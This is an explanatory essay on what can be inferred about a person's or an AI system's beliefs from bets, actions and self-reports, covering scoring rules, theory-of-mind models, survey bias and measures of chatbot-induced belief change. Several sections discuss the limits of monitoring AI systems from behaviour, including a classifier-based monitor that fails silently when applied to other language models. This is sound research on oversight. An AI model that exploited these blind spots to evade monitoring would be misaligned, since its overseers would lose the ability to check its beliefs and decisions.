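| Placebo | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The observer offers her a ticket that refunds its price if her husband stays paralysed. If he recovers, it pays $10 if he received the drug and nothing if he didn't. She will pay up to $7.50, because at that price a credence of 0.30 in gaining $2.50 balances a credence of 0.10 in losing $7.50. A dollar is worth four times as much to her if he recovers as if he stays paralysed, but this scales her gain and loss equally, so it doesn't change her price. From that price, the observer can infer her credence that he received the drug, given that he recovers, which is 0.30/0.40, or 3/4. With a similar ticket that is refunded if he recovers, the observer can infer her credence given that he stays paralysed, which is 0.20/0.60, or 1/3.

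The observer now knows two of her credences about the drug and can work backwards. Let *r* be her overall credence in recovery while she doesn't know which treatment he received. Her credence that he received the drug has to come out at the announced 50%:

*r* × 3/4 + (1 − *r*) × 1/3 = 1/2

The only solution is *r* = 0.4. If he recovers, her credence that he had the placebo is 1/4, so her credence that he had the placebo and recovers is 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. Dividing this by the 0.5 chance of the placebo gives 0.2, which was her original credence that he would recover if he had the placebo.

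Tsakas lists four conditions for a good proxy:

- Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, the wife must not care which treatment he had. This would fail if the drug had nasty side effects.
- Some result of the proxy must leave her original credence as it was. Here that result is the placebo, so the condition would fail if she expected a placebo effect.
- She must accept the announced chance of 50%.
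- She must think that the drug makes some difference to recovery. If she did not, her two credences about the drug would be equal and the equation would have no unique solution.

Assuming the first condition holds, an observer can check the last from her bets, but has to take the other three on trust. Small errors in those three can have large effects. Suppose the wife privately suspects that the doctors favour her husband and that his chance of getting the drug is 60%. If her credences in recovery with each treatment are unchanged, her bets will reveal credences of 9/11 and 3/7 instead of 3/4 and 1/3. An observer who still uses 50% in the equation will conclude that her original credence in recovery was about 0.07, a third of the true figure.

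Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in economics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption about the variable they are studying with a more plausible one about another variable. It is absurd to assume that the wife doesn't care whether her husband recovers, but much more plausible that, once she knows how he is, she doesn't care what was in the pills.

If no trial is under way, an observer can construct a proxy. Tsakas suggests asking experts to predict whether the husband will recover, then putting a green ball in an urn for each yes and a red ball for each no. The observer adds meaningless balls, half green and half red, and draws one ball from the urn. The wife learns its colour and what share of the balls of that colour represent real predictions. She then bets on whether the drawn ball represents a real prediction, once supposing that her husband recovers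 and once supposing that he does not. She has to think that the experts know something, but the observer needn't know how good she thinks they are.

The same design could help with voters who say their own candidate will win. They may be overconfident, or money may be worth more to them under one president than another, which would distort their bets. Observers could show them a forecast that may or may not be genuine and let them bet on whether it is. The design would not help with another of Baccelli's examples, an election expert who considers one candidate so disastrous that money would mean nothing to her if that candidate won. She expects the candidate to win, yet she would pay nothing for a bet on that result, just like someone certain the candidate will lose. The design fails here because a bet that counts only if the candidate wins gives her no reason to choose carefully.

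### People who are unsure of the odds

All of this assumes that people have exact credences and maximise expected utility. In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Lasse Mononen argues that this makes the problem much narrower than it looks. Mononen calls the failure to identify beliefs from choices a "knife-edge case" that usually disappears once people depart from expected utility and are unsure of the relative likelihood of every pair of outcomes that matter to them.

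Suppose the wife has no exact credence and thinks only that the chance of recovery is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. She judges each bet by whichever figure makes it look worst. She uses 0.1 for bets that would leave her better off after recovery than after paralysis, and 0.3 for bets that would do the reverse. The odds she accepts therefore jump at the point where she would be equally well off either way. If the observer adds $1 to her payoff on recovery, it takes another $4 on paralysis to bring her back to that point. The observer can learn the factor of four from this, and then work out 0.1 and 0.3 from the odds on either side of the jump.

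This result needs neither a drug trial nor any influence over the outcome. In practice, though, the jump may be hard to see. If the wife's range were 0.19 to 0.21, ordinary errors in the data could hide the jump, although complete and exact data would still identify everything in theory. The recovered range can also be hard to interpret. Baccelli notes that ranges inferred from choices seem to mix what people believe with how much they dislike uncertainty, so a wide range may belong to someone who knows little or to someone who is very careful. Tsakas adds that identification still fails in some theories that depart from expected utility. It also fails for people who maximise expected utility exactly, as standard theories of rational choice require.

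### Clicks, purchases and votes

Companies and governments seldom see anything as informative as a set of bets. Suppose a platform records that a parent has watched nine videos claiming that a vaccine is dangerous. The parent may believe the claim. Or they may think it very unlikely, but want to look into even a small chance because their child is due to be vaccinated next week. Or they may find the videos funny. Someone observing a bet at least knows the prizes, but the platform doesn't know what the parent gets out of watching.

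Purchases and votes are ambiguous in the same way. A household that buys health insurance may think an injury is likely, or that it is unlikely but would be especially costly. Someone who votes for a candidate promising more police may believe that crime is rising, or may know that it is falling and still want less of it. Mononen discusses how a government should get more people to wear seat belts. If people don't wear them because they think only reckless drivers crash, the government should tell them about the risks. If they find the belts uncomfortable, it should have the belts redesigned.

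A recommender system can predict a user's next click very well without answering such questions, just as the insurer can predict the wife's next policy. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that it has identified what its users believe.

An observer who makes some assumptions about people's stakes can still learn something about their beliefs. If a dollar is worth at most four times as much to the wife in one outcome as in the other, her even-odds bets show that her credence in recovery lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Changes in credence can be easier to measure than levels. Suppose a dollar is consistently worth four times as much to her if her husband recovers, and her credence in recovery rises from 0.2 to 1/3. The odds she gives to recovery double from 1:4 to 1:2, and the odds at which she bets also double, from 1:1 to 2:1. An observer who sees her bets and knows only that her stakes have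 stayed the same can infer this doubling without knowing her initial credence. But whatever changes a belief may also change the stakes. A film about rehabilitation could raise her credence in recovery and also give her more things to spend money on if he recovers, and her bets would reflect both changes.

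## What can be inferred by watching an agent act

A student leaves the office to buy lunch from a food truck. Three trucks sometimes come to campus, selling Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck, then turns back and buys Korean food.

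People who watch this scene infer from the short walk that the student likes Mexican food best and expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. They infer this false belief even though the truck never appears.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a computer model that reaches the same conclusions. The model is called Bayesian theory of mind. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to explain what others do by what they believe and want, and "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the rule of probability that the model uses.

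### Running a plan backwards

The model starts with how a sensible person would plan a trip to buy lunch. The person sees whatever is in their line of sight and updates their credences about which truck is where. At each step, they weigh how much they would enjoy each truck's food against the effort of walking. They usually take the best step, but sometimes a worse one. Given someone's tastes and initial credences, the model predicts which paths they are likely to take.

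Baker and colleagues then work backwards. They list many combinations of tastes and initial credences, and calculate how likely each would be to produce the path that the student actually took. Bayes' rule turns these figures into a probability for each combination:

P(beliefs, desires | path) ∝ P(path | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how plausible a combination was before the walk, and the researchers start by treating all combinations as about equally plausible.

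In the lunch example, a student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed behind the building. That leaves Mexican food as the favorite. A student who was sure the Mexican truck hadn't come would have had no reason to go and look.

We can infer less from the walk about how strongly the student expected the Mexican truck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going to look takes away 2 points of enjoyment. The trip is worthwhile if the student's credence that the Mexican truck is there, multiplied by the extra enjoyment of Mexican food over Korean, is more than 2. The credence must therefore be above 0.5 if Mexican food is 4 points better, but only above 0.1 if it is 20 points better. The bets on recovery involved the same kind of trade-off between the wife's credence and the value of her prizes. The model still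 gives more probability to a high credence, because a high credence makes the trip worthwhile for a wider range of tastes. This result depends on starting with all combinations of credence and taste as equally plausible.

Sixteen people watched 73 scenes of this kind and rated what the walker wanted and had believed. The correlation between their average ratings and the model's was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simpler model, in which the walker already knew where every truck was, could not predict the belief ratings at all. A model in which walking took no effort predicted them too poorly to be useful. A rule of thumb based only on which way the walker moved matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model (0.77), but did much worse on desires (0.62).

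In a second experiment, 176 people saw only a walker's path and had to work out where three food carts stood. The walker could see the carts when they came into view. The model's answers correlated with the participants' at 0.91. So an observer who knows what someone wants can use their behaviour to learn about the world as well as about their mind.

These figures measure agreement between the model and human observers. The student was a triangle on a screen, and the researchers had chosen its path, so there was no real belief to compare the answers with. Baker and colleagues think such inferences may well be accurate for people walking to food, since people probably plan short walks efficiently. They add that observers may also expect rational behaviour in settings where people don't plan well.

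### One walk, three explanations

People sometimes plan badly in predictable ways. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe Alice, who takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but turns off before she gets there and eats at a doughnut shop. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. Her walk has at least three explanations:

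- **A false belief.** Alice did not know that the nearer branch was open.
- **A preference.** She likes the second branch better than the first.
- **Weak will.** She meant to eat at the café, but could not resist the doughnuts once she was close to them.

The researchers model weak will with hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. In the simplest version, a reward *d* days away is worth 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. Someone who discounts like this would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to them now. But they would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, then change their mind when the thirtieth day came. If Alice discounts like this and doesn't foresee her change of mind, she will set out for the café and end up with doughnuts.

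Evans and colleagues put all three possibilities into one model and inverted it, much as Baker and colleagues had done. They also asked 31 people to explain the walk in their own words. Both the model's inferences and the people's explanations favoured false beliefs and preferences over weak will. Temptation explains the walk only if Alice values the café more than the doughnuts, but not so much more that she would have walked on.

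The order changed when participants knew more about the walker. In another experiment, they first saw two earlier trips that suggested the walker preferred the café, and they learned that the walker knew which places were open. They then rated temptation as the best explanation of the same walk.

Inferences about beliefs and desires also depend on each other. In another scene, Beth takes a long way round to the café, past a closed noodle shop. She may be avoiding the doughnut shop, or she may have wanted noodles and thought the noodle shop was open. Her route is evidence that she likes noodles if she thought the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

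As with seat belts, the right way to help Alice depends on why she acts as she does. Telling her about the nearer branch would help only if she didn't know it was open, and would make things worse if she was trying to eat fewer doughnuts.

### What the observer has to assume

Both models need a lot of information that the walk itself does not supply. The observer has to know what the walker could see, how much effort each route took, which beliefs and desires the walker might have, and how people turn these into plans. Baker and colleagues assumed that desires stay the same throughout a walk. They also left five of their 78 scenes out of the analysis because the walker's path was inconsistent with their assumption that the walker acts rationally.

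*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much has to come from these assumptions. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. The unknowns are the rewards, the agent's beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much the agent cares about the future. In a small problem with ten situations and three possible actions, there are 321 unknown numbers, and a complete record of how often the agent takes each action in each situation supplies only 20.

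A common way to close the gap is to assume that the agent's beliefs are correct, which leaves mainly the rewards to infer. This assumption makes the method useless for finding false beliefs, because it rules them out from the start.

The alternative is to assume that the rewards are known. Researchers have done this with professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game, and inferred what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. Few everyday choices have such an obvious goal. Someone walking past a row of shops might be looking for lunch, passing time or avoiding a colleague.

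### When the goal is known

Even a known goal may not be enough. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system whose decisions, results and goal are all visible to an observer. They assume the system has an internal model of how the world works and chooses whatever that model predicts will be best. They also assume the system is "grounded", meaning that its internal model gives the true probabilities of what would follow from every decision it could make in the environment where the observer has watched it.

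In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Whether a patient recovers depends partly on blood pressure, which has two levels, 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, but the observer can see only a patient's blood pressure, treatment and result, not their type. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Which treatment will the AI expect to work better for them?

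Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that the AI might have. Both agree with the facts in the second and third columns:

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Recovers on treatment 0 / 1 | Model A, level fixed at 1: recovers on 0 / 1 | Model B, level fixed at 1: recovers on 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
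| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |

An AI with model A expects treatment 1 to cure 80% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 to cure 20%. An AI with model B expects treatment 1 to cure 40% and treatment 0 to cure 80%. So the two AIs would choose opposite treatments for these patients, although they behaved identically before. Their models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was at level 1 anyway, and differ only about the other three types of patient, whom nobody has ever seen at level 1.

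The wife's bets were hard to interpret because nobody knew what money was worth to her. Here the observer knows exactly what the AI wants, and knows that its beliefs about its familiar surroundings are accurate, but doesn't know what it believes about circumstances that have not yet arisen.

The observer can still set limits on what the AI believes. Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients and recover on treatment 1 at level 1, so the AI must expect treatment 1 to cure at least 40% of patients on the second drug. On treatment 0, type 4 recovers and type 1 does not, so the AI must expect a cure rate between 20% and 80%. The AI could therefore believe that treatment 1 is anything from 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0 to 80 points better. This rules out a belief that treatment 0 is better by 50 points, but the AI could still choose either treatment.

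The theorem behind this example covers any change that fixes part of the environment at a known value. An observer can rule out a decision if and only if the lowest success rate the AI could expect from some alternative is higher than the highest it could expect from that decision. If no alternative passes this test, two internal models always exist that fit all the observed behaviour but favour opposite decisions, so further analysis of the same data cannot rule the decision out.

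The test is easier to pass when the new circumstances resemble common old ones. Suppose that 90% of patients had already been at level 1, and that among them treatment 1 had cured everyone who received it and treatment 0 only half. The AI would have to expect a success rate of at least 90% from treatment 1 and at most 55% from treatment 0, so the observer could be sure that it would not choose treatment 0. Watching the AI in several environments can also narrow these limits.

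Weaker assumptions widen the ranges. In the original example, if the AI's beliefs about its familiar environment may be slightly wrong, the range grows from between −40 and +80 points to between about −55 and +88. No decision can be ruled out if the observer knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, or if the AI has learned to pursue some goal of its own and the observer doesn't know how that goal relates to recovery.

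An observer cannot infer some beliefs from any amount of behaviour. For example, they cannot tell whether an AI thinks a particular patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group, such as another sex. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of behaviour is compatible with the AI believing that the change of group would have made no difference. Behaviour can therefore never show that an AI believes its decisions are unfair in this sense.

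Assuming grounding makes harm to beliefs harder to detect, because an AI that someone has misled about its surroundings is not grounded. If a faulty sensor had led the medical AI to believe that a useless treatment worked, an observer who assumed grounding would take its beliefs to be accurate and look elsewhere for the cause of its bad decisions.

### An experiment with known characters

Researchers studying people rarely have a correct answer to check an inferred state of mind against. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) avoided this problem by studying characters whose states of mind they had assigned. They had Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, play these characters in a text-based dungeon game. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from *Dungeons & Dragons*. The outlooks combine good,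 neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic, so there were 36 profiles in all. The characters crossed a grid of rooms, where they found treasure to take or leave and faced moral dilemmas.

Starace and Soule trained classifiers on records of these games, about 1.2 million behavioural sequences in all. The classifiers identified a character's motivation 98–100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but identified its moral outlook only 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

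The nine outlooks that the researchers call "belief systems" are not beliefs about facts. A lawful good character and a chaotic evil one could agree about what was in the next room. One small model also played every character. The 34% figure therefore does not measure how often an observer could tell whether somebody expects to find cake in a fridge.

In the experiment, states of mind were harder to identify when several of them led to the same action. A character may help a stranger out of kindness, because the rules require it, or to keep things in balance, and the help looks the same each time. Cruelty has fewer explanations, and the classifiers recognised chaotic evil characters 59% of the time but lawful neutral ones only 23% of the time. More data of the same kind helped little. When the researchers increased the share of rooms that tested a character's values from 30% to 81%, the accuracy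 of one kind of classifier rose only from 19% to 23%. The researchers can't say whether the behaviour lacked the necessary information or a better classifier could have found it.

Neither headline figure measures only what actions reveal. The classifiers also read questions that the characters asked during play, such as "Can I tell what that scepter is worth from here?", which reveals an interest in wealth without any action. The language model also played some characters oddly. One chaotic evil character, offered power by a warden who abused prisoners, reported the abuse to the authorities, yet the scoring system gave this 0.9 out of 1 for fitting the character's profile. Starace and Soule suspect that the model's safety training made it less likely to act cruelly. If so, some of the classifiers' mistakes may be due to how the model played the characters.

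A monitor that works well on one AI system could fail on another without giving any sign of it. Starace and Soule gave the same profiles to three other language models and ran the trained classifiers on the new games. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 22% for moral outlooks and to about 60% for motivations. For the largest of the three models, the classifier labelled 99% of the games lawful good. The three models played their characters about as faithfully as the original model, according to a separate judge, but in a different style.

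### Recovering beliefs when someone knows the answer

Newer systems do try to infer beliefs about facts. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bayesian method from grids to ordinary stories. It uses a language model to suggest what a character might believe and want, and to estimate how likely each combination is to lead to the character's actions. In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses and wants to make a beautiful bouquet. A monkey nibbles the roses without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them. *AutoToM* at first gives a 50% probability that she thinks the roses are fresh. It then takes into account her goal and actions, which fit together better if she hasn't noticed the damage.

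*AutoToM* averaged 81% on five sets of test questions, while GPT-4o, the language model it was built on, averaged 63% on its own. But each question has a correct answer only because whoever wrote the story chose one. A real florist who arranged damaged roses might have noticed the damage and hoped that the customer wouldn't. The method also keeps adding details to its account of a character until its confidence in an answer is high enough. That makes sense in a test where every question has an answer, but it may produce unjustified confidence when behaviour leaves a belief open.

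*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated pedestrians whose true beliefs can be looked up. The pedestrians choose between 24 destinations, such as places to eat or attend classes. All are open, but some pedestrians believe that certain ones are closed. A neural network receives ten of a pedestrian's past walks, five recent ones and part of the current one. During training it also receives the pedestrian's true preferences, beliefs and destination, which it has to infer when tested.

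The network was right about 76% of the individual beliefs, but most of these were beliefs that a place was open, so a program that always guessed "open" would also have scored well. For false beliefs, the researchers used a score that is high only if the network finds most of them and raises few false alarms. The network scored 33%, compared with 0% for always guessing "open". Removing the part of the network that represents beliefs changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by at most one percentage point. A system can therefore become good at predicting where people will go without representing what they believe.

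The network's main clue to a false belief is a change of habit. A pedestrian who has stopped visiting a café may think that it has closed. A real pedestrian might instead have stopped liking the coffee, but the network doesn't have to consider this because the simulated pedestrians' preferences never change. Doering and colleagues state that their results do not show that behaviour alone identifies beliefs, since the network was trained using the pedestrians' actual beliefs. To train it on real pedestrians, they would need to find out those beliefs some other way, most obviously by asking.

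## What people's own reports can and cannot show

An observer can ask the owner of the cake whether they still expect to find it. Asking also seems to solve the problem with bets. The paralysed man's wife accepts even odds on his recovery, but she could say that she thinks he has a 20% chance.

The trouble is that a careless or false answer usually costs the speaker nothing. Researchers who want better answers often pay for accuracy.

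### Paying for honest answers

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a reward or penalty from the probability someone reports and what then happens. A poorly chosen rule can reward people for exaggerating. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow, and starts with $10. One obvious rule counts rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and takes away $10 times the gap between the report and the outcome. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.7, she loses $3 if it rains and $7 if it doesn't, so her expected loss is 0.7 × $3 + 0.3 × $7 = $4.20. If she reports 1 instead, she loses nothing if it rains and $10 if it doesn't, so her expected loss is only $3.

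The quadratic rule squares the gap before multiplying by $10:

| Report | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Expected loss at a credence of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 0.7 | $0.90 | $4.90 | $2.10 |
| 0.9 | $0.10 | $8.10 | $2.50 |
| 1 | $0 | $10 | $3.00 |

Now honesty is the best policy. For any credence *p* and report *r*, the expected loss is

$10 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²]

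The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when the report equals the credence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls a scoring rule "proper" if people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

The formula also shows that the incentive to report honestly is weak when the report is close to the forecaster's actual belief. A forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 0.8 loses 10 cents on average, and may accept that loss to sound more certain.

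The argument for honesty also assumes that forecasters value the score in proportion to its size, a condition that *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) states. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer to report 0.5, which fixes the loss at $2.50 whatever the weather. In principle, the researcher should also measure people's attitude to risk, but *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) notes that a rule reflecting it is hard to find in practice.

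A stake in the outcome causes a worse problem. Because money is worth more to the wife if her husband recovers, she does best under the quadratic rule by reporting 0.5, the same wrong figure we would infer from her bets. If she would have answered an ordinary question truthfully, paying her for accuracy makes her answer less accurate.

Other people have a stake in what the listener does with their answer. Suppose a homeowner asks a roofer how likely the roof is to leak this winter, and the roofer will get a $2,000 job if the answer is alarming. Under the $10 rule, a lie can cost the roofer at most $10. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes adding payments that offset the expert's interest in the decision. To guarantee that honesty is the expert's best choice, whoever sets the payments has to know how much each decision is worth to the expert. With only partial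 knowledge, they can still limit how far the expert's report strays from the truth.

Scoring also requires an outcome that somebody can check, so nobody can score an opinion about whether a tax is fair. On a disputed question of fact, people who distrust the official figures may report what they expect the researcher to count as correct.

### Answers that express loyalty

Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions about the economy, and each group's answers tend to favor its own party. The two groups may really believe different things, or some people may be answering to show support for their party, which political scientists call expressive responding. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested for expressive responding by offering money for correct answers. People who know the right answer but prefer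 the loyal one should give the loyal one less often when it costs them money.

In the first experiment reviewed in *Expressive Survey Responding* (Malka and Adelman, 2022), some participants earned entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate by answering correctly. The average gap between the parties was 11.8% of the answer scale without this reward and 5.3% with it. In the second experiment, the gap was 14.5% without payment, 5.8% when participants were paid for correct answers, and 2.8% when they were also paid for admitting that they didn't know.

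The result for the last group mainly shows that many people had been guessing, so these figures don't establish that most of the gap was insincere. About half the answers in that group were "don't know", which the researchers placed in the middle of the scale. If the people who chose "don't know" were otherwise typical, that alone would cut a gap of 5.8% to 2.9%. A guess that favours one's own party may be sincere, since someone who doesn't know what happened to unemployment under a president they dislike may still believe that it probably rose.

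Malka and Adelman also point out that most of the questions were about matters people seldom argue over, such as how much the government spends on servicing its debt. In a similar experiment by Prior, Sood and Khanna, payment reduced partisan bias from 9.9% to 3.8% when the questions did not say who was president, but did not reduce it when they mentioned George W. Bush.

The political scientist Matthew Graham has since reanalysed 44 studies of expressive responding, covering 242 survey questions. Attempts to discourage expressive responding reduced the measured bias by about 25% on average, according to the summary in *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*. Graham found no sign that the problem was worse among strong partisans or educated people, although the main theories predict that it would be.

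In April and May 2025, Graham ran a further experiment, which Dolan (2025) describes in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. More than 2,800 Americans predicted official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet published, so nobody could look up the answers. Some would receive $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus and by 0.38 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's answers vary.)

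The bonus was a weak test of sincerity, since someone with a one-in-five chance of getting the right number would gain only 40 cents on average. But it did make people take longer and look up more information, and the gap hardly changed, so most of that disagreement was probably sincere. Graham expects the results to differ by topic, and about 40% of earlier estimates had also found no clear effect.

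### Answers meant to please the researcher

People who know they are in a study may guess what the researcher hopes to find and respond in a way that supports it. Psychologists and economists call the resulting distortion a demand effect. It is an obvious worry in research on AI persuasion, because someone who answers a question about vaccines, discusses vaccines with a chatbot for ten minutes, and then sees the same question again can easily guess what the study is about.

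*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) estimated how large such effects could be by creating them on purpose. About 19,000 people took part in online experiments with 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or doing dull work for pay. The researchers told some participants that they expected people to give or work more than usual, and others that they expected less. These hints changed behaviour by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers said that participants would be doing them a favour, the average rose to 0.6.

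Suppose that people rate a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and their answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. An effect of 0.13 standard deviations is then about 4 points, and an effect of 0.6 is 18 points. A change of 3 points after a chat might just be politeness, but a change of 15 points would be hard to explain that way unless the researchers had all but told people which answer they wanted.

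These tasks involved choices and effort, and reports of belief may respond differently because moving a slider takes no effort. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five survey experiments with more than 12,000 people and could not reliably produce demand effects, even when they paid participants to answer as the researchers expected. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tried to distort four well-known behavioural results by putting strong pressure on participants, but could not remove or reverse any of them. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. Demand effects are therefore a poor reason to dismiss a large change in reported belief.

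### Not knowing what changed one's mind

A researcher could ask people afterwards whether a chatbot had changed their minds, instead of comparing their answers. But people often don't know what influences them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. None mentioned its position when explaining their choice.

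In later experiments on choice blindness, people looked at two photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Both results cast doubt on people's answers to questions that require them to identify a cause, such as "How much did the AI influence you?" Neither result shows that people don't know what they believe. The shoppers did prefer the stockings on the right, even though they were wrong about the reason.

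People can also be wrong about whether their views have changed. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment with 965 students. Many of those who gave a different answer the second time said that their opinion had not changed. They may not have noticed that the question was the same, or may not have been paying attention. Some may have been right, since people often give slightly different answers to a repeated question for no particular reason.

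### Questions that change the answer

Questions can also change beliefs. An owner who is asked "Are you sure there's still cake in the fridge?" has a new reason to doubt it. Other questions make people form a view on something they had never considered. Malka and Adelman note that some respondents to political surveys, and perhaps most, put together an answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind. The question's wording affects what comes to mind.

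Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed people figures for small falls in unemployment and inflation, and asked whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. Some versions of the question mentioned President Obama and others the Republican Congress. With these answers scored as 100, 50 and 0, people rated identical figures between 5 and 10 points lower when the question named the party they opposed. Everyone saw the same numbers, so ignorance of them cannot explain the difference. Naming a party may have changed how people judged the figures, or only what they were willing to say about them.

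Asking a question before an experiment can also affect its result. Jordan and colleagues ran six experiments on each of three samples of American adults, 13,163 people in all. Each participant answered some questions only once and others twice. In one experiment, the researchers told some people that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. In one of the samples, this raised support for foreign aid by 11 points out of 100 among people who answered only afterwards, but by only 7 points among those who had also answered beforehand. The measured effect was smaller in 16 of the 18 comparisons when people answered twice. People may have wanted to seem consistent, or the first question may already have made them think about the issue.

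Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most studies. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes much of the random variation, so a study that would need about 1,000 people if it asked once may need only 200 to 600 if it asks twice. The questions were mostly about policy, and factual beliefs may behave differently. But if the same pattern holds, studies that ask about a belief before and after a conversation will tend to slightly underestimate the conversation's effect.

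### What a slider measures

Researchers who study how AI influences beliefs often have people rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after interacting with an AI system. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) did this with 304 people in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. For factual claims, 0 meant "certainly false" and 100 meant "certainly true". For opinions, the scale ran from complete disagreement to complete agreement.

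They calculated the belief shift as

*a* × (*after* − *before*)

where *a* is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. Someone who moves from 60 to 85 after the AI supports a claim has a shift of +25. Someone who moves from 60 to 40 has a shift of −20, which means that they moved away from the AI's position. Some studies ignore direction. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), for example, reports the absolute size of the change, so moves from 60 to 40 and from 60 to 80 would both count as 20.

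Subtracting a person's answer before a conversation with an AI from their answer afterward removes some of the errors that affect both. If someone always overstates their belief by 10 points to sound loyal, the difference will still be right, except near the ends of the scale. It will be wrong if the conversation makes them feel more loyal or more eager to please. People may also change their answers because they have had longer to think, so researchers who want to know what the AI contributed need to compare them with people who did not interact with it.

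The design of the slider also affects the result. Wu and colleagues did not let participants choose 50 because they wanted them to take a side. Someone with no idea had to choose 49 or 51, and later moving the two points from one to the other would have counted as a change of stance. Participants could also see their first answer while giving the second, which may have encouraged some to stay close to it.

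A single number also leaves out how firmly someone holds a belief. Two people might both give a claim a credence of 0.7, one after hearing an anecdote and the other after reading a hundred studies. One good counterargument might move the first person to 0.4 and the second hardly at all. If a chatbot showed the first person a hundred invented studies and they still reported 0.7, the number would not show that their belief had become much harder to correct.

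A chatbot can also change the assumptions behind a belief. Suppose a user already distrusts a vaccine, and in a conversation about it the chatbot persuades them that health agencies routinely hide bad results. The user's slider rating for the vaccine may stay at 20, but they will ignore the next warning an agency issues. A slider about the agencies would have shown the change if the study had included one.

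Wu and colleagues did find an unexpected belief of this kind, because they asked participants which side they thought the AI had taken. Some people who seemed to be resisting the AI had misunderstood its position. Participants moved away from the AI's actual position in 19.3% of cases, but away from the position they thought it had taken in 12.2%.

Most beliefs that a conversation could affect will not appear on any questionnaire. Someone who asks a chatbot about a vaccine may come away with the right idea of its risks and a false belief that the local clinic has closed, which a questionnaire about vaccine risks would miss. Adding questions helps only with beliefs that the researcher can anticipate, and each added question may itself cause doubt.

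Finally, two answers given close together cannot show how long a change in belief lasts, so researchers need to ask again later. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the median participant took 32 minutes to complete 25 claims and some introductory material, so the second answer about a claim came at most a minute or so after the first. Duration matters because a false belief may do little harm if it fades within hours but may affect many decisions if it lasts for years.

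### Good enough for what?

Defenders of self-reports can accept all this and reply that people's answers still predict what they will do, which is surely true for many everyday beliefs. A traveller who says that the last train leaves at eleven will probably turn up shortly before eleven. Like the owner of the cake, the traveller has a definite belief, has no reason to hide it, and will rely on it. An observer learns more by asking the traveller one question than by watching them walk around town all afternoon. Many of the false beliefs that AI systems cause will be of this kind.

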